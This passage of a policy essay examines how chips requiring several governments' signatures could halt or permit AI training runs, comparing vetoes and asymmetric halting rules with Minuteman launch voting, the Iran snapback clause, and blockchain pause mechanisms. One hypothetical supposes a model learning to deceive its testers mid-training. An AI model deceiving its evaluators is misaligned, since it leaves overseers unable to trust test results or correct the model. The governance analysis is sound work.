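They think this is more feasible if governments can separate the chips used for AI research from those that run finished models, since a veto over the latter could shut down critical systems. The fallback ruleset could separate them by allowing ordinary use but not research. They also expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

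Governments could use their power to block training to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. They could also use it to demand concessions unrelated to AI, such as on trade, and the chips would stop whatever a government's reason for refusing to sign. Still, giving every government a veto is the most cautious rule available for deciding whether to continue training.

### Why a veto can also protect the least cautious member

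The same veto also makes the rules harder to tighten. If every approver must sign a new restriction, the government least worried about the risk decides how strict the rules are. Aarne and Petrie expect larger groups to be more tolerant of risk for this reason. For example, if each approver had an independent one-in-ten chance of objecting to a restriction, three approvers would all accept it 73% of the time, and nine only 39% of the time.

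Suppose nine custodian governments have allowed a training run to use a certain amount of computation, and halfway through, tests suggest that the model is learning to deceive its testers. Eight governments want to lower the limit and one refuses, so the old limit stands. Under the basic procedure, five of the eight can still refuse to extend the old rules, which stops every chip once those rules expire, and hold out until the ninth government gives in. They would have to threaten a complete shutdown to get a moderate restriction. If only four governments were worried, they couldn't make that threat, because blocking an extension takes five.

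Setting different thresholds for different changes might help. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a complete update might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within an agreed range. The custodians could go further and let any three of them lower the limit on computation but require six to raise it. Lowering the limit below what a training run had already used would in effect halt it, so the chips would have an asymmetric halting rule built in.

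It would work only for limits that the governments had expressed as numbers in advance. A chip can easily check whether a number has gone down, but not whether a thousand lines of new code are stricter than the old ones. The new limit would also have to reach the chips, and their owner could block it until the current version expired. If five governments then extended the old version, the lower limit would never take effect, so the custodians would also need to rule out such extensions.

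Another solution is to start with very strict rules. A veto protects whatever rules are already in force, so if the first version banned all large training runs, every exception would need every government's signature, and the most cautious government would decide whether to allow it. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting such rules after a major AI incident that convinces everyone the risks are real but leaves their extent unclear. They combine the strict start with a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive.

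A ratchet would reassure owners that nobody could impose abusive new rules on them later. But the governments could not withdraw an exception that turned out to be a mistake. Better algorithms could also make training runs below the original limit dangerous, and the governments could not lower the limit in response.

### Whether governments would keep to the agreement

Once the chips need several signatures, no government can rewrite the rules alone. A country with its own chip industry could still leave by making ordinary chips, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to work out when cheating would pay. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the bloc that cheats first goes on to win if there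 is no catastrophe. Cheating pays only if:

W × (1 − p) × q > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such good odds very unlikely. But the result depends heavily on how much a bloc wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie concede that a more realistic assumption could make cheating more tempting.

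They conclude that rules enforced by the chips could be less stable than an agreement only to monitor one another, because a bloc that had secretly removed the controls from its own chips would be racing against rivals whose chips were still restricted. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, since enforcement is what distinguishes it from ordinary arms control.

Rival blocs would also have to trust hardware they did not make. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. This would reduce the danger of a hidden back door, but it would also create another mutual veto, because either bloc's processor could stop the chip through sabotage or an accidental fault.

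### How much of this exists

Nobody appears to have built a chip that needs several governments' signatures. In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Ansari rated off-switches built into chips as requiring R&D, meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Control of training runs by several parties got the lowest rating, speculative. Such shared control also has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories, or how much delay the signatures would add.

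What the chips should do when a signatory does not respond is also still unsettled. This seems more of a political problem than a technical one, because engineers could program the chips either to stop or to carry on. The governments would have to choose between risking an unnecessary stop and letting a training run continue without hearing from every signatory.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. If work had begun in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block with defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

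Some of the groundwork exists. Nvidia's H100 already checks at startup that its firmware carries a valid signature. According to *can hardware save us from software*, a LessWrong forum post, developers demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, and flexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding that month. But the devices were not ready for deployment, according to the post, and no flexHEG projects were active when it appeared. Hardware security is expensive and may not bring in much revenue, so companies have little reason to adopt it on their own.

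More recent work has not filled the gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include licences that chips can check offline, and four require an authority's approval before training, but the comparison has no category for a quorum of governments. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the simpler method of gathering the chips into monitored facilities where the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. That should be more reliable than an untested chip, but only while the operator is willing to cut the power.

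*Resourced Authority* (August 2026) models licences that carry a budget of computation and an expiry date. In this model, the real governing authority is whoever holds the signing key that the chips accept, whether that is a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent who keeps the key on everyone's behalf. The chips can enforce the budget and the expiry date by themselves, but they cannot determine whether an AI system has caused harm, so the key holders need another way to find out before they sign again.

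## Minuteman missiles: votes to launch and the power to inhibit

Chips that need several governments' signatures are still a proposal, but the US Air Force has required several crews to cooperate in launching nuclear missiles since the early 1960s. The Minuteman is an intercontinental missile kept in an unmanned underground silo. The first became operational in December 1962, and by 1975 there were 1,000. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975) describes a squadron as fifty missiles and five underground launch centres, each with a crew of two. Each centre was responsible for ten missiles, but any centre could start the launch of any missile in the squadron.

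Only the president can order a launch, and a crew "votes" for it by checking that the order is genuine and then turning its keys. The voting rules matter when something goes wrong, for example, if a crew acts without an order or refuses a real one, or if an attack destroys most of the centres.

### Two votes, or one vote and six hours

The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) is a declassified study of the first Minuteman design. James Fletcher, an aerospace executive, chaired the committee, which reported in September 1961, more than a year before the missile entered service. The design worked as follows:

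| Orders that reached the missiles | Result in the 1961 design |
|---|---|
| Launch orders from two centres | The countdown starts |
| A launch order from one centre, then silence | The missiles launch after six hours |
| A launch order from one centre, then an inhibit order from another | The missiles go on hold |
| The same, then a launch order from a second centre | The countdown starts despite the inhibit order |

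Equipment in each silo recorded which centre had sent a launch order and ignored further launch orders from that centre, so a crew could not vote twice. The inhibit order guarded against a crew sending a launch order through error, confusion or disloyalty.

The power to inhibit a launch was much weaker than a veto. The designers also worried that, if one launch centre could block a launch permanently, a single enemy agent there could disable the whole squadron, so they let a second launch order override the inhibit order.

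Two of the five centres could vote to launch even if the other three objected, so preventing an immediate launch required four centres to hold back. This asymmetric rule favours action, whereas the rules proposed for AI training favour stopping.

Later sources confirm most of this for the modern missile. 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a photo caption from February 2016, states that two different votes enable a launch. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the current Minuteman III, Wiese reports that the votes must come from two separate crews and that several centres can override a single centre that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. He doesn't mention a timed single vote. A single-vote mode still existed as a backup in 2001, but the six-hour delay is documented only for the 1961 design and may have changed.

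### Why silence counted as consent

The timer existed because an attack might destroy four of the five centres. Under a strict two-vote rule, the surviving crew could not launch its fifty missiles, so an enemy could disable a squadron without hitting a single silo. Letting any crew launch alone immediately would have been too dangerous, so the six-hour delay gave any other surviving crews time to object.

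According to Builder and colleagues, the first silos could run on their own batteries for six hours. If an attack cut the outside power, the missiles might have launched only just before the batteries ran out, or not at all.

John Bower, an analyst at RAND, proposed a different solution, which the U.S. Air Force report reproduces. A launch order would expire after a short time, perhaps five minutes, unless a second centre confirmed it. Freezes on some blockchain systems similarly lapse after a fixed time. This rule would prevent a lone crew from launching merely by waiting. To keep the squadron usable after an attack, a surviving crew could check whether any other centres responded. If none did, its next launch order would be valid immediately.

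A roll call is quicker than a timer and doesn't count a crew's failure to object as agreement. However, it can't show whether a centre has been destroyed or just has a broken cable. Bower accepted this, and presented the squadron's ability to keep working after an attack had cut it into several pieces as an advantage. But each isolated piece might contain only one crew, which could then launch alone.

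The committee preferred another safeguard, which would work alongside the votes. Each centre would send a continuous tone to its own ten missiles to keep them locked. The crew would switch off the tone to permit a launch. If the tone stopped for any other reason, the missiles would also unlock, but launching them would still require the usual orders. The engineers called this "fail-enabled". They rejected a fail-safe version, in which losing the signal would have kept the missiles locked, because one explosion that cut a centre's cables would have disabled ten missiles.

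With both the timer and the tone, silence removes an obstacle to launching, whereas the expiring licences that Petrie proposes would make silence stop the chips. The missile engineers chose their design because they were worried about losing the ability to launch.

The committee recognised that safeguards against an unwanted launch could go too far. It pointed out that having no missiles would prevent such a launch but leave the country in what it considered the least safe military position. It recommended every safety measure that did not make the force less usable, and admitted that nobody had yet settled the right balance when safety and usability conflicted.

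### A code from outside the squadron

The votes protected against one rogue crew, but in the early years the crews already had everything they needed to launch. Blair (2015), a Princeton scholar and former Minuteman launch officer, writes that until 1977 the panel for unlocking the missiles had to show eight zeros. The crews knew this, and their checklist included confirming the zeros before turning the switch.

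Blair's evidence about the code of eight zeros is stronger than the Air Force's statement to Congress that nobody had ever used one to enable or launch a Minuteman. A 1973 manual shows the panel set to zeros, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The March 1978 version adds that step. A declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, describes removing the code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, a crew could unlock its missiles only with a code sent in a genuine launch order.

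The change was partly meant to save money. The command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons, and the outside code was meant to compensate.

As another backup, the second vote could come from an airborne command post instead of another launch centre, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, an appendix to a history of the Minuteman, explains that the aircraft cannot control the missiles until the ground crews allow it or the silos lose contact with the launch centres.

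According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, crews must send the missiles a kind of stand-down order every six hours. If they fail to respond within ten minutes of the prompt, the missiles begin to accept launch commands from the aircraft. A missed response here transfers authority to the aircraft's crew but does not launch anything, which is considerably safer than the six-hour vote.

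### One rogue crew

Suppose all five centres are working and one crew sends a launch order without authority. Under the 1961 rules, an alert crew at any of the other four could put the missiles on hold within six hours.

But the hold did not cancel the first launch order. A single order from another centre would now start the countdown, and someone had to act at every silo to return the missiles to normal. Some centres might not know the missiles were in this state. The U.S. Air Force committee feared that the crews would by then be "quite trigger happy", and that one might act on any message that sounded like an emergency. It recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay.

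Custodians of a training run could create the same problem when they vote to resume after a halt. If six of nine must approve and five approvals never expire, a single vote months later could restart the run, even if the first five governments have since learned something alarming. Approvals should therefore expire, and every custodian should be able to see how many are still in force.

A rogue crew could also try to block a genuine launch, but two other crews could override it. A custodian who halts a training run in bad faith would be harder to overrule, because six of the nine would have to vote to resume.

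### One surviving crew

If an attack destroyed four centres, nobody on the ground could inhibit the fifth. In the 1961 design, the fifth centre's crew could then launch the squadron by sending one order and waiting six hours. The timer was meant to allow this, but it would equally have allowed a launch by a crew that had misunderstood its orders or gone mad. After 1977, the crew would also have needed the outside code.

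If a training licence needs signatures from six of nine custodians, a lone surviving custodian could not keep a run going. Stopping is usually the right result for training, whereas the missile designers believed that a disabled force might invite an attack.

The run could stay stopped indefinitely, however, if too few custodians were left to restart it. One remedy, based on the example of the Air Force's aircraft, is to appoint deputies in advance. If each custodian had a deputy elsewhere who could sign after the custodian had been out of contact for a fixed period, the number of required signatures would not have to fall. A timer that reduced that number to one would be much riskier, because a custodian could cut off the others and wait for the time to run out.

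### Two crews in league

Under the 1961 voting rules, two crews that conspired could start the countdown for all fifty missiles with their two orders, and the other three centres could not stop it. Each crew had two officers, so this would have taken four people. If Blair is right about the code, no technical barrier outside the squadron would have prevented it before 1977.

The tone system would have limited two conspiring crews to launching their own twenty missiles, because each of the other centres would have kept its own ten locked as long as its signals kept arriving. But someone who cut the cables carrying those signals would have unlocked the other thirty.

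The Air Force required two people for almost every operation involving nuclear weapons, but the committee thought a system capable of launching fifty missiles at once needed more. It also questioned the usual calculation, which squares the chance of one person going wrong to get the chance of both doing so. This is valid only if the two act independently, and the committee doubted that people in similar surroundings do. It noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts.

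For example, if two crews each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting without orders, and they act independently, the chance that both act is one in a million. If one crew's action gives the other a one-in-ten chance of following, the chance that both act is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher.

Two conspirators could do less harm under an asymmetric rule for AI training, because they could halt the run but would need six signatures to keep it going. But governments are not independent either. Six of them might rely on the same mistaken safety report or give in to pressure from the same powerful ally, so requiring six signatures provides less protection than it would if the governments decided independently.

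### Permissive action links and AI training

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a nuclear precedent for the idea that several parties should sign before a large training run begins. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorised codes. The paper says these locks require more than one person, and concedes that a similar requirement for AI chips may seem drastic.

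The Minuteman precedent is useful for deciding who may start a training run, but it has little to do with stopping one. A launch is a single irreversible act, and neither the lock nor an inhibit order can stop a missile that has left its silo. According to the National Park Service, a crew would finish its part in under five minutes, and the missiles would reach their targets about half an hour later.

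A training run lasts weeks or months, and its operators can pause it and resume later from a saved copy. The custodians therefore have many chances to change their minds, but a lock that opens once at the start requires their approval only then.

Missile crews also differ from custodian governments as voters. The crews share a commander and training, and they carry out an order that someone else has given. The governments would have to judge for themselves whether a model was becoming dangerous, and they would have their own interests in the answer. Two crews that disagree about a launch order can check the same codes, but governments would have no equivalent way to check whether an AI system is safe.

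The Minuteman crews' daily test of the inhibit command would transfer well to AI training. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes how the crews send the command to every missile, using the real code, to verify that they can prevent a launch. The missiles are idle, so the test disrupts almost nothing. A full test of the stop switch on a training run would interrupt the work, but the custodians could test one site at a time or during scheduled maintenance. Without such tests, they might not discover that a switch had failed until they needed it.

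## The Iran nuclear deal: sanctions that one state could bring back

The governments in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, unlike missile crews, had to judge one another's conduct. Any one of them could start a process that would end Iran's relief from UN sanctions unless there was broad agreement to keep it. Governments have invoked this rule twice, with very different results.

The deal's formal name is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Its participants were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, the others agreed to lift sanctions, including those the UN Security Council had imposed between 2006 and 2010. All fifteen members of the Council endorsed the deal on 20 July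 2015, according to the UN record of the meeting.

### How one notice could end the relief

The mechanism, usually called snapback, is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. It has four steps:

1. A participant state notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. The Council votes within thirty days on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
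3. If the resolution passes, the relief continues.
4. If it does not pass, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Normally, a government that wants sanctions has to win this vote, but under snapback, the governments that wanted to keep the relief had to win it. France, for example, could send the notice and then veto the resolution to continue the relief, and the sanctions would return even if the other fourteen members had voted for the resolution.

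| Decision | Ordinary Council rule | Rule in Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the sanctions back | Nine votes and no veto | One notice, then thirty days without a resolution to continue the relief |
| Keep the relief after a complaint | No vote needed | Nine votes and no veto |
| Lift the sanctions again later | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |

Germany's power was weaker because it has no veto. After a German notice, the sanctions would return only if a permanent member vetoed continued relief or at least seven of the fifteen members declined to vote for it. The seven comes from the formula used for expiring licences, 15 − 9 + 1.

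Sanctions relief continued by default until a state complained, and would then expire after thirty days unless renewed. Nine custodians of a training run could adopt a similar rule, under which the run would continue until one of them objected and then stop unless six voted to continue. Without vetoes, however, a lone objector could only force a vote, because the other eight could outvote it.

The operators of a training run could also use the thirty days to hurry to finish it, so the run would probably have to pause while the custodians deliberated. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a notice ending permission to use military force after sixty days might lead the countries involved to fight harder before time ran out.

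### Why the negotiators reversed the veto

Galbraith, a law professor, says the clause solves a problem with the Council's voting rule, which makes resolutions hard to pass and hard to undo. A permanent member can keep a resolution in force by vetoing its repeal, a power that the lawyer David Caron called the "reverse veto". The United States used it to stop the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq after the first Gulf war, and had the same power over the sanctions on Iran.

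Lifting those sanctions meant giving up that power. If Iran later broke the deal, the Council would have to vote for new sanctions, and Russia or China could veto them. Galbraith writes that the countries most worried about Iranian cheating could not be sure of winning that vote, so their negotiators insisted that any one participant be able to bring back the old sanctions.

Russia and China therefore gave up their veto over the return of the sanctions. Two limits probably made this easier to accept. The whole resolution would expire after ten years if nobody had used the clause, and restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed in line with the deal.

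The low threshold increased the risk of arbitrary use, because a state only had to believe that another was failing to meet its commitments. Galbraith thought this requirement gave just enough protection for the mechanism to be lawful. She considered the low threshold worthwhile in this case because it made the deal possible, but advised the Council to set higher thresholds in most future resolutions, such as requiring two permanent members or a majority of the Council to act together.

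### A notice from a state that had left

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later, on 20 August, US secretary of state Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the deal.

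The US case rested on the text of Resolution 2231, which names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and has no procedure for removing a state that leaves. Opponents argued that a government could not abandon a deal and still be a participant in it. The law firm Steptoe had read the deal similarly in *Germany, France and the UK Begin the JCPOA's Dispute Resolution Mechanism Process*, pointing out that only the "complaining party" in the deal's dispute procedure could notify the Council. This suggested that the United States could not act if the Europeans chose not to.

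Thirteen of the fifteen members rejected the notice, and the Council's presidents refused to put a resolution to the vote. Both sides could then claim that the Council's inaction supported them, because thirty days without a resolution had restored the sanctions if the notice was valid, but the thirty days had never begun if it was not. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but most governments ignored this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

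The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that even after leaving the deal, the United States could still veto a resolution to continue sanctions relief if another participant sent a notice. It kept this power because its veto came from its permanent seat on the Security Council.

A treaty among nine custodians would have to deal with both the power to block renewal and the power to halt a run. Suppose one custodian leaves and the licence still needs six signatures. Blocking renewal would then take three of the remaining custodians instead of four, whether the treaty removes the leaver or counts it as a permanent refusal. A leaver that kept its stop switch could still halt the run alone, so the treaty should specify when a departing member loses its switch and who disables it. A halt already in force should probably survive the departure of the government that ordered it, because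 members with the power to expel could otherwise use it to silence an objector.

### The notice of August 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. According to the UN record of the debate that followed, the French representative said that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded every limit in the deal.

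The E3 also faced a deadline. The resolution's ten-year term would end on 18 October 2025, so they had to give notice by mid-September for the full thirty days to pass in time. When a power to halt something has an end date, its holders have a reason to use it just before it expires, even if they would rather keep negotiating.

On 19 September, the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The vote was again four in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the UN record. The thirty days ended at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, the evening of the 27th in New York.

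The resolution to continue the relief fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. Sanctions proposed in the ordinary way would almost certainly have failed too, because Russia and China could have vetoed them. In 2025, therefore, the reversed rule prevented two states from defeating a majority, rather than letting one state do so. Only the United States has tried to use the clause almost alone, in 2020, and its attempt failed.

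Russia and Iran also disputed the E3's right to use the clause. The Russian representative called the three countries "chronic violators" of the deal. A document circulated by the UN (2025) sets out the argument that a state must exhaust the deal's own dispute procedure before it notifies the Council. That procedure could take up to 35 days and went through a joint commission of the participants, then their foreign ministers or an advisory board. The E3 had begun it on 14 January 2020, according to Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*. The British representative replied that the resolution required only a notification by a participant that believed there was significant non-performance.

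No court or umpire was responsible for settling the matter. In both 2020 and 2025, the outcome depended on how other governments reacted, so a rule that formally required only one state needed considerably more support in practice. A lone custodian of a training run would face the same difficulty if the operators could decide whether its halt was valid. Chips that check signatures could not assess the custodian's reasons either, so the treaty could require the run to stop first and let the members argue about the reasons afterwards.

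### Whether the threat worked before anyone carried it out

Galbraith expected the clause to be useful even if nobody invoked it, because governments that can end an arrangement have more influence over how the others behave. She also expected them to hesitate, since acting alone can harm them politically and the threat may be more useful than carrying it out. The E3's conduct fits this. Any one of them could have sent the notice, but they sent it together, more than five years after beginning the dispute procedure.

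The clearest success of the threat to restore sanctions was the deal, which might not have existed without it. But the threat did not keep Iran within the deal's limits after 2019. China's representative blamed the United States, saying its "maximum pressure" policy had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits. If so, the threat had become weak because Iran had less to lose. A threat to halt a joint training run would be weak for the same reason against a government that could train a similar model alone.

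Resolution 2231 records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. Any state considering a notice therefore had to weigh the risk that Iran might end the remaining inspections.

The notice itself may have had more effect than the threat of one, because the resolution allowed a state to withdraw the notice within the thirty days if the dispute was settled. The E3 offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September, twelve days after the notice, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo that, according to Russia, covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities. France considered this insufficient because Iran had still not revealed the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The notice may have prompted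 the agreement, but Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Once the E3 had carried out the threat, they could no longer use it to bargain. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called negotiation with the United States "a pure dead end" in remarks recorded by the UN on 26 September.

### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

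More than a year later, governments still disagree about whether the sanctions exist. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and their allies on the Council hold that the old resolutions are back in force. Those resolutions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise missile development, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* reports that China and Russia do not consider themselves bound by them. Russia told the Council in March 2026 that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, as a UN transcript records.

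The sanctions returned automatically, but the Council still had to arrange their supervision. The old resolutions provided for a committee of Council members, the 1737 Committee, and a panel of independent experts to report violations. When the Council allocated the chairs of its subsidiary bodies for 2026, Russia and China would not accept the committee, and the other side would not leave it out. By August, the dispute had held up the appointments for a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). In March, the United States used its turn as Council president to act as the committee's chair and draft a report, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*. Russia and China blocked the Council's work programme for March.

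The panel of experts never started work because appointing its members takes consensus, which the Council could not reach (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate for another year, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. A permanent member could therefore block UN monitoring of the sanctions even though it could not block their return.

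An asymmetric halting rule could fail in the same way. If one custodian can halt a training run but all nine must agree on who inspects the data centres, one unwilling custodian can block the appointment of inspectors, leaving the halt formally in force with nobody checking whether the machines have stopped. The custodians would need to appoint the inspectors before the run began, and no inspector's term should end during a halt.

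### Inspections, talks and the way back

Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. Snapback did not cause this refusal, which began before the E3's notice, but the return of sanctions has not ended it. According to AP, the IAEA's last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms at up to 60% purity, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to it.

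Progress briefly seemed possible in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding to end a war that had begun earlier that year. The US government said Iran had agreed to invite the inspectors back, according to AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). Two days later, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead, but Tehran said they would have to wait for a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

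By September the war was in stalemate. That month the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). In November, Grossi told the board that inspectors had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In December, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to the state broadcaster, Press TV (2026, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*).

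Sanctions relief would be hard to restore even if talks succeeded. The E3 could cancel the snapback by themselves until the thirty days ended, but lifting the sanctions now takes nine Security Council votes and no veto. An agreement between Washington and Tehran would not be enough, because France or the United Kingdom could veto a resolution to lift them. The ten-year expiry no longer helps Iran, since Resolution 2231 cancels it once the old sanctions have returned. The US representative said in 2025 that diplomacy could still remove the sanctions, but Resolution 2231 does not specify what Iran would have to do or who would verify it.

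Requiring six votes out of nine to resume a training run would be a much easier test than this, because no single custodian could block a restart. The custodians could also agree in advance on what evidence would justify a restart, which might reduce the training time lost to arguments. They should also make sure that everyone remains subject to inspection after a halt. A stopped run leaves behind a partly trained model, and a government that stopped cooperating could hide a copy of the weights much more easily than Iran could hide 440 kilograms of uranium.

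## Blockchain systems that are easier to freeze than to unfreeze

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies. Software carries out decisions on a blockchain, whereas no machine applies the sanctions on Iran, so governments can still argue about whether those are in force. A smart contract is a program stored in the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A thief who finds a flaw in a contract can empty it within minutes, so many developers include a way to pause it. They often give this power to a council with a multi-signature wallet, an account that acts only when a set number of members sign.

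Some of these systems deliberately make pausing easier than resuming. Base's *Pause activity*, a guide for token issuers on the Base network, describes separate permissions for pausing and resuming, so an issuer can give more people the power to stop a token than to restart it.

### Compound's pause guardian

Compound is a lending service built from smart contracts, and holders of its COMP token vote on its rules. In its second version, an account called the pause guardian could stop certain functions. Gauntlet's *Guide to protocol risk controls* lists four such functions for systems of this type: depositing, borrowing, transferring, and liquidating (selling the collateral of a borrower whose debt has grown too large). The pause guardian is usually a community multi-signature wallet.

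Only a vote of the token holders could undo the guardian's pause. According to Compound, a proposal needs the backing of 25,000 COMP to go forward. It then goes through a review period, a vote and a final delay, which together take about a week.

OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm that audited the design, pointed out that customers could still withdraw their deposits and repay their loans during a pause, so a mistaken pause did not trap their money. According to Compound, the guardian in the third version can also pause withdrawals.

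Compound used a pause of this kind in November 2025, when its risk adviser, Gauntlet, became concerned about two related tokens that three Compound markets accepted as collateral. Token holders were already voting on tighter lending rules, and Gauntlet recommended stopping withdrawals until the vote was over. The vote passed on the evening of 4 November. Two of the markets later reopened, while Gauntlet suggested that customers add money to the third to cover a possible shortfall, according to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*. The pause gave a slow decision time to take effect, and a quick halt in AI training is best used for the same purpose.

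### ZKsync's short and long freezes

ZKsync is a network that processes transactions and records the results on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. ZK Nation's *Schedule 3* sets out ZKsync's current emergency rules. A Security Council of eight companies, most of them blockchain security firms, can freeze the network. Three members can impose a "soft freeze" of twelve hours, and six can impose a "hard freeze" of seven days. Six members must agree to lift either freeze early.

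The council had twelve members until token holders voted in April 2026 to remove the four who were individuals. The ZKsync Security Council (2026), which proposed the change, said that upgrades had become less frequent and that banks interested in the technology preferred companies as members. The proposal kept most thresholds at the same proportion of the council but left the soft freeze at three signatures, so that at least three members would always be involved.

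| Action | Signatures needed from 12 members | Signatures needed from 8 members |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze for 12 hours | 3 | 3 |
| Freeze for 7 days | 9 | 6 |
| Unfreeze early | 9 | 6 |

This had a side effect that the proposal does not discuss. When the council had twelve members, the nine who had not signed a soft freeze were just enough to lift it. Now a soft freeze signed by three members leaves only five others, one too few to lift it, so any three members can keep the network frozen for the full twelve hours. The harm is small because the freeze still expires.

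ZKsync also limits repeated freezes, which would otherwise let a few members keep the network stopped. In the version that OpenZeppelin (2024) audited, the council had to wait three days before another soft freeze and two weeks before another hard one. Under the current rules, once the council has used both kinds, it cannot freeze the network again until an emergency upgrade passes. That upgrade needs approval from six council members, five members of a separate body called the Guardians, and three signatories from the ZKsync Foundation.

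A short freeze is useful only if members can sign it quickly. According to ZK Nation's *ZIP-2 — Security Council Response Time Test-Run*, the council held a drill on a test network on 2 December 2024, aiming to collect three signatures within three hours. Members now commit to responding within six hours. If they do, they should have about six more hours to decide on a longer freeze before a short one ends.

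### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown

MakerDAO, now called Sky, issues DAI, a digital currency meant to stay at one US dollar. People create DAI by locking up other assets as collateral. Holders of a token called MKR used to vote on the rules, so somebody could have acquired enough MKR to win a vote and steal the collateral.

Emergency Shutdown gave a minority of MKR holders a defence. MakerDAO's *ESM* explains that holders could deposit their tokens in a special contract, and once the deposits reached a threshold, anyone could shut down the whole system. DAI holders and borrowers would then claim their share of the collateral. Nobody could reverse the shutdown, although developers could launch a replacement system.

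Depositors lost their tokens permanently, even if the shutdown never happened. This discouraged frivolous attempts but also made justified ones expensive. A majority could also disable the mechanism, and might do so if it saw deposits building up. MakerDAO therefore advised a minority to coordinate before depositing, preferably without revealing its size.

*Emergency Shutdown*, a copy of an early MakerDAO manual, lists a threshold of 50,000 MKR. By 2022 it was 100,000, and MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (2022) increased it to 150,000.

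The main worry was that somebody could make money from a shutdown. An attacker could borrow MKR and sell it, trigger the shutdown, and buy the tokens back after the price collapsed. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, an analysis from 2022, estimated whether this would pay:

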